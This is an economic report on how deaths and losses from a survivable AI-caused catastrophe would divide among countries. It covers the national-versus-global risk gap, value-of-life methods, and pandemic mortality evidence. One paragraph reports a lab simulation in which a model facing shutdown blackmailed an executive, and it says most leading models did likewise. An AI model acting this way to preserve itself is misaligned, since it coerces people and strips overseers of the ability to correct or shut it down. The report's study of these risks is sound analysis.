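# How the Harm of a Survivable AI Catastrophe Would Divide Among Countries

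## What a survivable AI catastrophe is, and what a country's share of it means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters of very different sizes. The worst is human extinction, in which everyone in every country would die. Humanity would survive smaller disasters, such as a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that shuts down power grids, or a financial crisis, but some countries could lose far more than others. If a catastrophe killed 50 million people, nearly all the deaths might occur in a few countries, while most others suffered little more than a recession.

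Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and the governments of those countries decide how much risk the companies may take. A government that expects its own people to escape most of the harm from a catastrophe may tolerate risks that people elsewhere would refuse.

A survivable catastrophe is a disaster that kills very many people or destroys a great deal of wealth, but from which humanity as a whole recovers. A small country could still lose most of its people in such a disaster and never recover.

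### Why economists separate disaster from extinction

In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh observes that the shocks economists usually study have one feature in common: recovery is possible. Output falls and people suffer, and then rebuilding begins. He sets extinction apart with a standard formula for social welfare:

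W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and E is the average over possible futures. The survival term S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, so extinction removes all later wellbeing from the sum. A pandemic or a financial crisis lowers c_t for some years, after which it recovers.

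Leigh's formula has a single consumption path for the whole world. If we split that path by country, a disaster can change one country's path sharply and another's hardly at all, so countries can bear different shares of the harm. The survival term can't be split this way, because it goes to zero for everyone at once.

The upper limit of a survivable catastrophe depends on whether recovery remains possible, not on the number of deaths. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture groups a disaster that permanently rules out recovery with extinction, even if some people survive. He also cites work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who found that disasters can reduce welfare far more than lost consumption suggests, especially when deaths are counted as well as lost output. An estimate of how the harm divides among countries therefore has to include deaths as well as economic losses.

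### How large a disaster has to be

Published thresholds for the least harm that counts as a catastrophe differ by a factor of 200,000. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a similar scale, giving several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order as separate examples of catastrophic harm.

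California's legislature set a far lower threshold. Its 2025 law on large AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The choice of threshold affects how uneven the harm looks. An incident that kills 60 people will usually kill all of them in one country, so a low threshold produces a sample made up mostly of events in which one country bears all the harm. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures are better for studying national shares, because a disaster of that size may or may not spread across many countries. COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, gives a sense of the scale. Under both their definition and California's,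 either deaths or financial losses are enough, so a financial crisis with few deaths can qualify.

### How AI could cause one

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people operating it. A catastrophe could start through misuse, an accident or loss of control, though the evidence is better for some combinations of cause and catastrophe than for others.

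Misuse is the most direct way AI could cause a pandemic, though an accidental release from a laboratory could also start one. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites a historical search that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed nine people. He concludes that lack of capability held the attackers back, and that AI may be weakening that constraint.

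Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their cyber operations. That is still much less serious than a blackout across a continent. California's lawmakers also allowed for attacks that nobody orders. AGORA's copy of the law lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and, separately, a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

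The financial case has the least support. The risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report* cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and labour markets, among other things, but none deals with financial crises. Leigh mentions financial accounts, along with networks and laboratories, as places where a system pursuing the wrong goal could do serious damage. Chin describes a mechanism that would fit a financial crisis. In tightly coupled systems, minor failures can interact and cascade even when each part works as intended, and where many AI agents deal with one another, investigators may be unable to trace the harm to any one of them. Trading programs that all sold on the same signal would be an example.

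Evidence for loss of control comes largely from tests. Leigh recounts a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model, working as a company's email agent, learned that an executive planned to shut it down. The model threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models also used blackmail most of the time in the same scenario. Nobody was harmed, and blackmail in a simulation falls far short of causing a power grid to fail.

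The route to a catastrophe probably affects both how likely the harm is and how it divides among countries. An attacker can choose a target country, while an accident begins wherever people are using the system. In either case, a contagious pathogen may then spread the harm far from where it started.

### Measuring a country's share

The host country is the one where the AI developer is based and whose authorities regulate it. Harm outside that country is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide to run the risk. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, firms and states capture much of the gain from a frontier technology but bear only a fraction of the possible loss. Chin defines externality in nearly the same way but classes chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that their consequences stay mostly with those involved in the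 activity. That seems wrong for a pandemic, because most of the dead would have had no part in building, regulating or misusing the model.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 50 million people, the expected loss is 50,000 lives a year. A country that would suffer 1% of those deaths has an expected loss of 500 lives a year.

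That 1% is the country's national share of harm, the part of a catastrophe's worldwide harm that falls on it. On its own the figure means little, since 1% would be a light blow to India and a crushing one to Estonia. The natural yardstick is the extinction share, the part of the worldwide harm of extinction that falls on the country. By head count it equals the country's share of world population. Dividing one by the other gives relative exposure:

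relative exposure = national share of harm ÷ extinction share

A country with 4% of the world's people and 1% of the deaths has a relative exposure of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. For deaths, the ratio also equals the country's death rate divided by the world's death rate, which is often easier to find in data. Suppose that a catastrophe kills 50 million of the world's 8 billion people, and that 90% of the deaths fall on countries with 5% of the population:

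| | People | Deaths | Share of deaths | Share of world population | Relative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | 320 million | 0.5 million | 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| Countries hit hardest | 400 million | 45 million | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Everyone else | 7,280 million | 4.5 million | 9% | 91% | 0.10 |

The host country loses about 1.6 people in every 1,000, against about 6 in every 1,000 worldwide. Its relative exposure is well below 1, but it still fares worse than most of the world. The population-weighted average of relative exposure is always 1, so when a few countries take most of the harm, most people live in countries below that average. If the host country were picked at random, it would probably be one of these, but the traits that make a country a centre of AI development, such as wealth and dense digital networks, may also change how much harm a given disaster does there.

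No country can lose more people than it has, so its relative exposure cannot exceed world population divided by total deaths. That limit is 160 if 50 million people die, 10 if 800 million die, and 1 at extinction. The lower limit is much looser, because a country with 4% of the world's people could in theory lose no one until the disaster had killed everyone else.

Head counts leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and nobody can assign those generations to present-day countries. Head counts also complicate measures of economic loss. If a financial crisis destroyed the same fraction of output everywhere, a country with 4% of the world's people and 20% of its output would bear 20% of the loss. Its relative exposure by head count would be 5, although its citizens had lost the same fraction of their income as everyone else. A relative exposure for economic damage is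 hard to interpret unless the analyst states how they weighed a dollar lost in a rich country against a dollar lost in a poor one.

### The claim, and who has most to fear

National and global interests already diverge over extinction. The Australian Treasury lecture describes survival as a global public good: one country's spending on safety lowers the risk for all, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay. A host country with 4% of the world's people would bear 4% of the harm of extinction, and if its government counted only that, it would ignore the other 96%. The claim that uneven harm separates national from global interest even further holds only if the host country's relative exposure is below 1. It holds in the example above, where the host government would ignore 99% of the harm. If the same country instead suffered 20% of the deaths, its government would have more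 reason to prevent this catastrophe, relative to the harm worldwide, than to prevent extinction. The size of the national-global gap, which is the extra risk a government accepts when it counts only its own gains and losses, also depends on what the country stands to gain.

To estimate a country's share of the harm, an analyst specifies a catastrophe and its worldwide harm, then divides the direct deaths and damage among countries using evidence from comparable past events. The analyst then adds second-round losses, which reach a country through food, fuel, trade or supply chains after a disaster elsewhere. The total gives the national share of harm, and dividing that share by the extinction share gives relative exposure. The analyst next compares the country's expected loss with its expected gain to find how much risk its government would accept. The last steps are to compare that level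 of risk with what a government counting everyone would accept, and to check whether real regulators leave out harm abroad.

Several writers expect poorer countries to suffer the heaviest losses. If they are right about deaths and damage, rich host countries will tend to have a relative exposure below 1, as the claim requires. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. They define the Global South as more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore. They expect AI that matches or surpasses people at economically valuable work to do disproportionate harm there, and they describe six ways it could.

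Five of the six start from weaknesses these countries already have. Economies that grew by supplying cheap labour lose their advantage when firms in rich countries automate the work and bring it home. Recurring armed conflict becomes deadlier as foreign powers supply AI weapons, including to groups that could never build them. Weak courts and regulators leave citizens with little defence against AI-assisted repression. High trust in technology and less schooling make people easier to manipulate. Cultures with little presence in training data lose further ground to Western ones. Most of this is slow damage to societies, but the section on conflict also covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and new biological weapons.

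The sixth is mass death caused by AI that pursues goals at odds with human values. Abungu and colleagues barely rely on the existing weaknesses in their reasoning here. They call mass-casualty events "particularly unjust" when technologies that are built in rich countries and mainly benefit them cause such events in poorer ones. They do not estimate how the deaths would divide among countries, but a reader can accept this judgement about fairness whatever the division.

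Other researchers stress the same mismatch between who bears a risk and who decides on it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, ask what role Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic AI risk. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has limited infrastructure and influence.

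Weak institutions plausibly make a disaster worse. It is less clear whether they raise a country's share of the total harm, because that also depends on how much of the disaster reaches the country. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure is probably still below 10%. A country that runs little of its economy on AI has less to lose when AI systems fail, but its low use of AI does not protect it from a virus.

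## Setting the benchmark: how an extinction risk looks to one government

If a government counts only its own country's 4% of the deaths in an extinction, how much risk it accepts depends on how much of the gain it also ignores. It would accept 25 times too much risk if it ignored none of the gain.

### Deriving the gap

Suppose an AI project brings the world a gain B and, with probability p, causes a harm H. The analyst measures both in the same unit, such as lives or money. The expected loss is p × H, and the world comes out ahead if the gain is larger than that:

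p < B/H

Now suppose one country receives a share b of the gain and suffers a share h of the harm. If its government counts only its own people, it compares a gain of b × B with an expected loss of p × h × H, and it accepts the project if

p < (b/h) × (B/H)

The government's limit divided by the world's limit is b/h, the national-global gap. If b/h is 5, the government accepts up to five times as much risk as it would if it counted everyone. If b/h is 1, the two limits are the same. If b/h is below 1, the government is more cautious than the world as a whole should be.

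Suppose an AI system for medical research would save 800,000 lives but might kill all 8 billion people. The world should accept it only if the risk of extinction is below 800,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the host country has 320 million people, 4% of the total, and that 160,000 of the lives saved are there because its hospitals get the new treatments first. Its government would compare 160,000 lives with 320 million and accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000. The gap between the two limits is a factor of 5 because the host gets 20% of the gain and bears 4% of the harm.

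The formula assumes that the gain arrives whether or not the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe would wipe out the gain too, the same limits apply to the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of to p. The ratio is still b/h, and the difference is negligible for small risks.

Extinction removes one of the two unknowns. Everyone dies, so h equals the extinction share, whichever technology caused the disaster and wherever it began. For a survivable catastrophe, h is the extinction share multiplied by the country's relative exposure, and so

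gap for a survivable catastrophe = gap for extinction ÷ relative exposure

as long as the country's share of the gain is the same in both cases. If the host country in the medical example had a relative exposure of 0.25 to some pandemic, its gap would rise from 5 to 20. With a relative exposure of 4 it would fall to 1.25.

So extinction already produces a gap in any country whose share of the gain differs from its share of the deaths. A host country probably has a gap above 1, because it collects much of the profit, the tax revenue and any military advantage. A country with 4% of the world's people and 1% of the gain has a gap of 0.25, and its government would refuse three-quarters of the range of risk that the world should accept. Governments can therefore disagree about a risk of extinction even though each would lose everything. A government can also ignore 96% of the harm and still choose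 the right level of risk, if it ignores 96% of the gain too.

### Paying for safety

The gap is wider when a government pays to reduce a risk than when it decides whether to allow a project, because it bears the whole cost of the safety measure while people everywhere share the protection. The government keeps all the money it saves by skipping the measure, so b is 1 and the gap is 1/h. For a country with 4% of the world's people, the gap for an extinction risk is 25, meaning the world would gain from a measure that cost up to 25 times as much as this government would be willing to pay.

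In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good. He defines an existential risk as a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Even a large nation that reduced this risk, he adds, would capture only a small part of the value. The Australian Treasury lecture also calls survival a global public good.

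He thinks the problem is worse than for most public goods, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Even a world government might capture only a small fraction of the benefit, the part that goes to people now alive. He estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. The 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number. On these figures, counting everyone alive instead of one country's people multiplies the stakes by about 25, and adding future generations multiplies them by about another million.

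Future of Humanity Institute (2017) applies the public-good argument to disaster risk reduction in general. The argument is weaker for disasters short of extinction, because a country can stockpile vaccines for its own citizens or protect its own power grid, and such measures may do little for anyone else. No country can protect only its own citizens from extinction. Providing a public good does not always require cooperation, however. Bostrom points out that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, whereas a single state that refused to give up a dangerous technology could undo everyone else's restraint.

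### Do borders matter more than short-sightedness?

Some economic models of existential risk leave this problem out. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster technological development can make humanity safer, partly by bringing protective technology sooner and partly because a planner becomes more willing to pay for safety as wealth grows. The planner in such a model weighs consumption against danger on behalf of society as a whole. Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version, from 2020, prompted an online exchange about how much it matters that the model has no national borders.

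One critic thought that assuming a single planner left out nearly all of the problem. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in wars, so there would be no arsenals. It would also have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19 early. But each real state is a small part of the world, and states take dangerous steps because they fear being conquered or falling behind technologically, a fear that doesn't go away when they get richer.

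According to the reply, states do coordinate badly, but their neglect of the future matters more. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own people, its willingness to pay for a given reduction in existential risk might rise about tenfold. If it cared only about Americans but valued future ones as much as present ones, the increase would be many orders of magnitude.

The tenfold figure was a reasonable guess. The United States has 330 million of the world's nearly 9 billion people, so counting foreign deaths equally with American ones would multiply the value of safety by about 27. The factor is smaller if the government puts a lower money value on lives in poorer countries. If it valued lives in proportion to income, a country with 4% of the world's people and 20% of the world's income would multiply the value by 5.

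The critic answered that caring about the far future also raises the stakes of controlling it. Some scientists had argued for a preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly because they feared totalitarianism over the long run. The critic also thought that present-day states would secure nearly all the benefits of safety if they bargained effectively in the interest of people now alive.

The two sides were partly talking about different terms of the formula. The tenfold estimate concerns h, the share of the harm that a country counts when valuing safety, while the worry about races concerns b. Overtaking a rival can be worth a great deal to the winner and nothing to the world, since the rival loses what the winner gains. The national gain can then exceed the world's, which puts b above 1 and can make the gap larger than 1/h. A government that cared more about its own future citizens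 would not necessarily have a smaller gap, because it would also care more about who dominated that future. It seems safest to treat the tenfold figure as an estimate for safety spending by states that are not racing each other.

### The case that self-interest is enough

Despite the gap, even 4% of an enormous harm may justify a large national effort. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it does for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is far worse than most disasters considered in this field but need not mean extinction.

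Their calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the money value governments put on preventing one death. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If people would pay an average of $1,100 each to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $11 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

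Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
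2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion, so the benefit to Americans alone exceeds the cost. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, so the benefit is still $517 billion even if the government ignores everyone born later.

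Most of these choices lower the estimated benefit relative to the cost. Shulman and Thornley count all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end. They also think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, the Department of Transportation's main value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

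The 0.1-point reduction is the least secure step, because they reach it by judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, based on published estimates, mainly those of the philosopher Toby Ord, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would fail on their most cautious assumptions but still pass on the more standard ones, with a benefit of about $800 billion.

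The package's cost is also a poor guide to the cost of regulating AI companies. Shulman and Thornley's items total about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for defence against pandemics. If a rule delayed or stopped an AI project, the country would lose its share of the project's gain, which could be much larger than a research budget.

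Shulman and Thornley explicitly assume that everyone faces the same risk of dying, which is the most important assumption for a study of national shares. It means the United States suffers its population share of the deaths, so its relative exposure is 1 by assumption. This is exactly right for extinction but may be badly wrong for a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people and leaves 4 billion alive. If Americans are less exposed than other people, the benefit to them of preventing it shrinks in proportion.

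They also have a second argument that avoids the assumption. Economists estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year to Americans, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This argument starts from harm the United States suffered, so it doesn't depend on how the rest of the world fared.

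A government acting in its own interest can justify this package and still spend far less than would be best for the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that also lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. A 0.1-point reduction saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. If every life were valued at $7 million, the discounted benefit would be about $17.8 trillion, so a government acting alone would reject measures costing between $646 billion and $17.8 trillion, even though they would be worth their cost to the world.

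### Jones's estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) reaches even larger numbers from the same starting point. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output, in response to COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American GDP per person.

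A large willingness to pay justifies safety spending only if the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the best ratio is 1.8%.

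In his full baseline, the risk of extinction over a decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. People who care nothing for later generations should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

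Besides the baseline case, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from zero to 2% and the other uncertain numbers varied widely. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, the best level is zero when the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline values are unchanged. These results depend heavily on how well safety spending works, on which there is hardly any evidence.

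Jones's model has one representative person, with American values for life and consumption, and no rival states or governments hoping that another will pay. Leaving out differences in exposure is reasonable for extinction, since everyone dies, but leaving out the size of the country is less reasonable. A small country's citizens value their own lives as much as the model assumes, but their combined budget buys less safety for the world. If the model's baseline describes what the whole world's output could achieve, a country with American income levels but less than about a quarter of world output would spend nothing on safety when acting alone, because even its first dollar would cost more than it returned to its own citizens.

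Both calculations support a limited version of the claim that self-interest is enough. If protection works about as well as these writers assume, a very large country should pay for a good deal of protection against extinction out of self-interest. If it spends much less than that, its government is failing its own citizens, perhaps because politicians look no further than the next election. Indifference to foreigners can't fully explain the shortfall. A small country has a much weaker selfish reason to pay, although it would lose just as much per person.

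Neither calculation shows how much risk a government would accept in return for the gains from AI. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on safety. He reports that his earlier work considered AI that raised growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary mortality. A selfish country might therefore spend heavily on safety research and still approve a dangerous project.

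### Counting deaths or valuing them

The shares so far count every death equally. An analyst could instead value each death by what the victim would have paid to avoid the risk. Richer people can pay more, so this method puts a higher value on deaths in rich countries. It can greatly change a country's share of the harm.

Suppose a catastrophe kills 1 million people in a rich country and 19 million elsewhere. An analyst values each death at $10 million in the rich country and $0.5 million elsewhere. The rich country's loss is then $10 trillion and everyone else's is $9.5 trillion. The rich country has 5% of the deaths but 51% of the monetary loss.

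This choice has caused an international dispute before. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) recounts how a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel in 1995 valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and governments implicitly rejected it in the summary they negotiated.

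Bressler and Heal cite a serious argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for using values of life that vary with income. If people would pay at most $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, a rule that makes them pay $70 leaves them worse off by their own judgement. A single high value for every life could force poor people to buy safety features they would rather do without. The argument holds when the people protected by a rule also pay for it.

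The argument for valuing lives by what the people at risk would pay fails when one group gains and another bears the risk. Bressler and Heal describe a factory whose pollution kills people in a poor town that gets nothing from the factory's production. Residents would pay for protection at a rate of $5 million per life, against a national average of about $11 million. Using the higher figure makes the factory more likely to fail a cost-benefit test, and the town loses nothing if it does. Some economists defend the lower figure by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Within one country, taxes and benefits might supply some of that compensation. Countries share no tax authority, and Bressler and Heal point out that nobody compensates people in Niger for deaths caused by American emissions.

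A catastrophe caused by AI would resemble the climate case if the host country took much of the gain and foreigners suffered most of the deaths. Bressler and Heal expect the decision about climate deaths to set a precedent for other global harms. They give the example of safety rules for high-security biological laboratories, where a leak could start a pandemic abroad.

Bressler and Heal prefer to adjust every gain and loss for income, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. With standard assumptions, this adjustment cancels the difference in what rich and poor people will pay for safety, so all deaths count equally. It also makes a dollar of profit in a rich country count for less than a dollar of income in a poor one. American agencies currently use one national average to value all deaths but leave other gains and losses in ordinary dollars. Bressler and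 Heal consider that better than valuing deaths by income, but less consistent than adjusting everything.

### Using one measure throughout

Gain, harm and benchmark must all be measured the same way. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the rich country in the example above has 320 million of the world's 8 billion people and hosts a project that gives it half of the gain in dollars. Values of life rise in proportion to income, so its people earn 20 times as much as everyone else. If everyone died, the country would suffer 4% of the deaths but 45% of the loss in dollars. The table shows the gap for extinction and for the catastrophe that kills 20 million people.

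| | Money throughout | Adjusted for income throughout | Gain in money, deaths by head count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's share of the gain | 50% | 4.8% | 50% |
| Extinction share | 45% | 4% | 4% |
| Gap for extinction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| National share of harm | 51% | 5% | 5% |
| Relative exposure | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gap for the catastrophe | 0.98 | 0.95 | 10 |

The first two columns are based on very different ethics but give nearly the same results. In both, the host government would accept slightly too much risk of extinction and slightly too little risk of the smaller catastrophe. In the last column the gap is 10 or more, mostly because the host's gain is measured in dollars while deaths are counted equally regardless of income. An analyst who compared the host's 51% share of the monetary loss with its 4% share of world population would make the opposite kind of mistake and put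 its relative exposure at almost 13.

The near-agreement comes from the numbers in this example. If the host's people earned six times as much as everyone else, its gap for extinction would be 2.5 in money and 3.6 after adjusting for income, so a consistent analyst still has to choose a measure and defend it.

Smaller choices need the same care. If an analyst counts years of life lost instead of deaths, a country with a young population has an extinction share larger than its share of the world's population. If the harm includes losses to future generations, the gain has to include AI's benefits to them. Incomes converted at market exchange rates give different shares from incomes adjusted for local prices, so the analyst has to use the same method for gains and losses.

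Bressler and Heal recommend publishing the number of deaths before assigning them a money value, and then explaining how the conversion works. For a national share of harm, that means reporting each country's deaths and population, so that readers who reject the money values can recalculate the result.

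## Estimating how pandemic deaths would divide among countries

The number of people a pandemic kills in one country depends on how many live there, how many of them catch the disease, how often it kills those who do, and how many lives protective measures save:

deaths = population × share infected × fatality rate − deaths averted

The fatality rate is the fraction of infected people who die. In this formula, the share infected and the fatality rate are the values expected if nobody responded to the disease. The last term covers the effects of treatment, border closure and vaccines. Real data rarely separate these effects from the other terms. For example, a fatality rate from a country with good hospitals already reflects treatment, so an analyst who starts from it should not subtract the benefit of treatment again.

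Travel and crowding raise the share of people infected. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would fare in global catastrophes, crowded living conditions appear to affect the number of cases but not necessarily the death rate. The review lists obesity, smoking, heart disease and the age of the population among the factors that make a pandemic worse, and adds that the effect of age varies between pandemics. Poverty raises the fatality rate through malnutrition and untreated illness. Poor countries also tend to prevent fewer deaths, because they have fewer hospital beds and usually get vaccines later.

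### The calculation for two invented countries

The table compares two hypothetical countries of 100 million people each. In the rich country, 20% of people are over 65, and in the poor one 4% are. Without intervention, a new disease would infect 50% of people in the rich country and 70% in the poor one, where homes are more crowded. It kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else infected. Treatment and vaccines avert 60% of the deaths in the rich country and 10% in the poor one. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a disease that kills 1% of infected people at every age.

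| | Rich country, disease deadliest to the old | Poor country, disease deadliest to the old | Rich country, disease equally deadly at all ages | Poor country, disease equally deadly at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share infected | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Fatality rate | 1.08% | 0.296% | 1% | 1% |
| Deaths without protective measures | 540,000 | 207,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Deaths averted | 324,000 | 21,000 | 300,000 | 70,000 |
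| Deaths | 216,000 | 186,000 | 200,000 | 630,000 |
| Relative exposure | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 1.52 |

The last row treats the two countries as the whole world. With the first disease, the rich country's better medicine almost offsets its older population, leaving it slightly worse off than average. With the second, age no longer matters, and the rich country's relative exposure falls by more than half. The two great pandemics of the past century or so differed in much the same way.

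### The influenza pandemic of 1918

Records from 1918 are the main evidence that a pandemic kills far more people in poor countries. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) used death registers from places that kept good ones. They counted excess deaths, meaning deaths from any recorded cause above the number expected in normal times.

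CIDRAP's *Study* (2006), a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes research on pandemic deaths in 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces. Wisconsin lost 0.25% of its people, while India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8%, about 31 times the share. Income per head explained about half of the variation in death rates. A 10% higher income went with a 9% to 10% lower death rate, so places with twice the income had roughly half the death rate.

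Murray and colleagues applied this relation to the incomes and populations of 2004. They projected that a similar pandemic would kill 62 million people (range 51 million to 81 million), with 96% of the deaths in developing countries. Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would each have about 30% of the deaths. The median projection for the United States was 297,000 deaths, or 0.5% of the total. The country had 4.6% of the world's people at the time, so its relative exposure was 0.1.

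This is probably too low. The US health department expected 1.9 million American deaths from a pandemic like that of 1918, which would raise the country's relative exposure to about 0.65 if the rest of the projection were right. The projection also assumes that the relationship between income and death rates in 1918 holds at the much higher incomes of 2004. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson pointed out that this gives rich countries a third of their 1918 death rate, which he called perhaps rather optimistic. Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP, saw no basis for expecting better care than in 1918. He argued that rich countries' hospitals had almost no spare capacity and that factories abroad made about 80% of pharmaceutical products.

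Countries' actual death rates are a safer guide. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) compiles them for 48 countries with 92% of the world's people. It estimates that influenza killed 40 million people between 1918 and 1920, or 2.10% of the world's population. The United States lost about 550,000 people, or 0.52% of its population, so its relative exposure was 0.52 ÷ 2.10, or 0.25. India lost 5.2% of its population and had 42% of all the deaths, so its relative exposure was 2.5.

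Barro and colleagues scale the pandemic's deaths to the 2020 population and get about 150 million worldwide and 6.8 million in the United States. The American figure applies the world's death rate to Americans, which assumes a relative exposure of 1. At the actual American death rate in 1918–1920, the toll would be about 1.7 million. Anyone using a national projection of this kind needs to know whether it applies the country's own death rate or the global one.

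Some of the country figures may also be badly wrong. Estimates from Japan's vital records put its death rate between 0.47% and 0.88%. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, Chandra (2013) instead used population counts for each prefecture and found a loss of about 3.7%. That estimate would raise Japan's relative exposure from 0.4 or less to about 1.7. The world total is uncertain too, with estimates from 25 million to 100 million. If 550,000 Americans died, American relative exposure is between 0.4 and 0.1 across that range, well below 1.

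### COVID-19

The same calculation for COVID-19 puts the United States above 1. The best source is *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), which estimates excess deaths in 194 countries for each month of 2020 and 2021. For each country, it projects the number of deaths expected without the pandemic, mostly using the figures for 2015 to 2019, and subtracts this from the actual number.

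Only 100 countries had monthly national death counts for the pandemic, including just 6 of the 47 in the World Health Organization's (WHO) African region. The researchers had to estimate deaths in the rest. For India, they used data from 17 of its 36 states and territories and assumed that these made up their usual share of the country's deaths. For countries with no counts at all, they predicted deaths from reported COVID-19 deaths, test results, lockdown rules, temperature, income, and rates of diabetes and heart disease.

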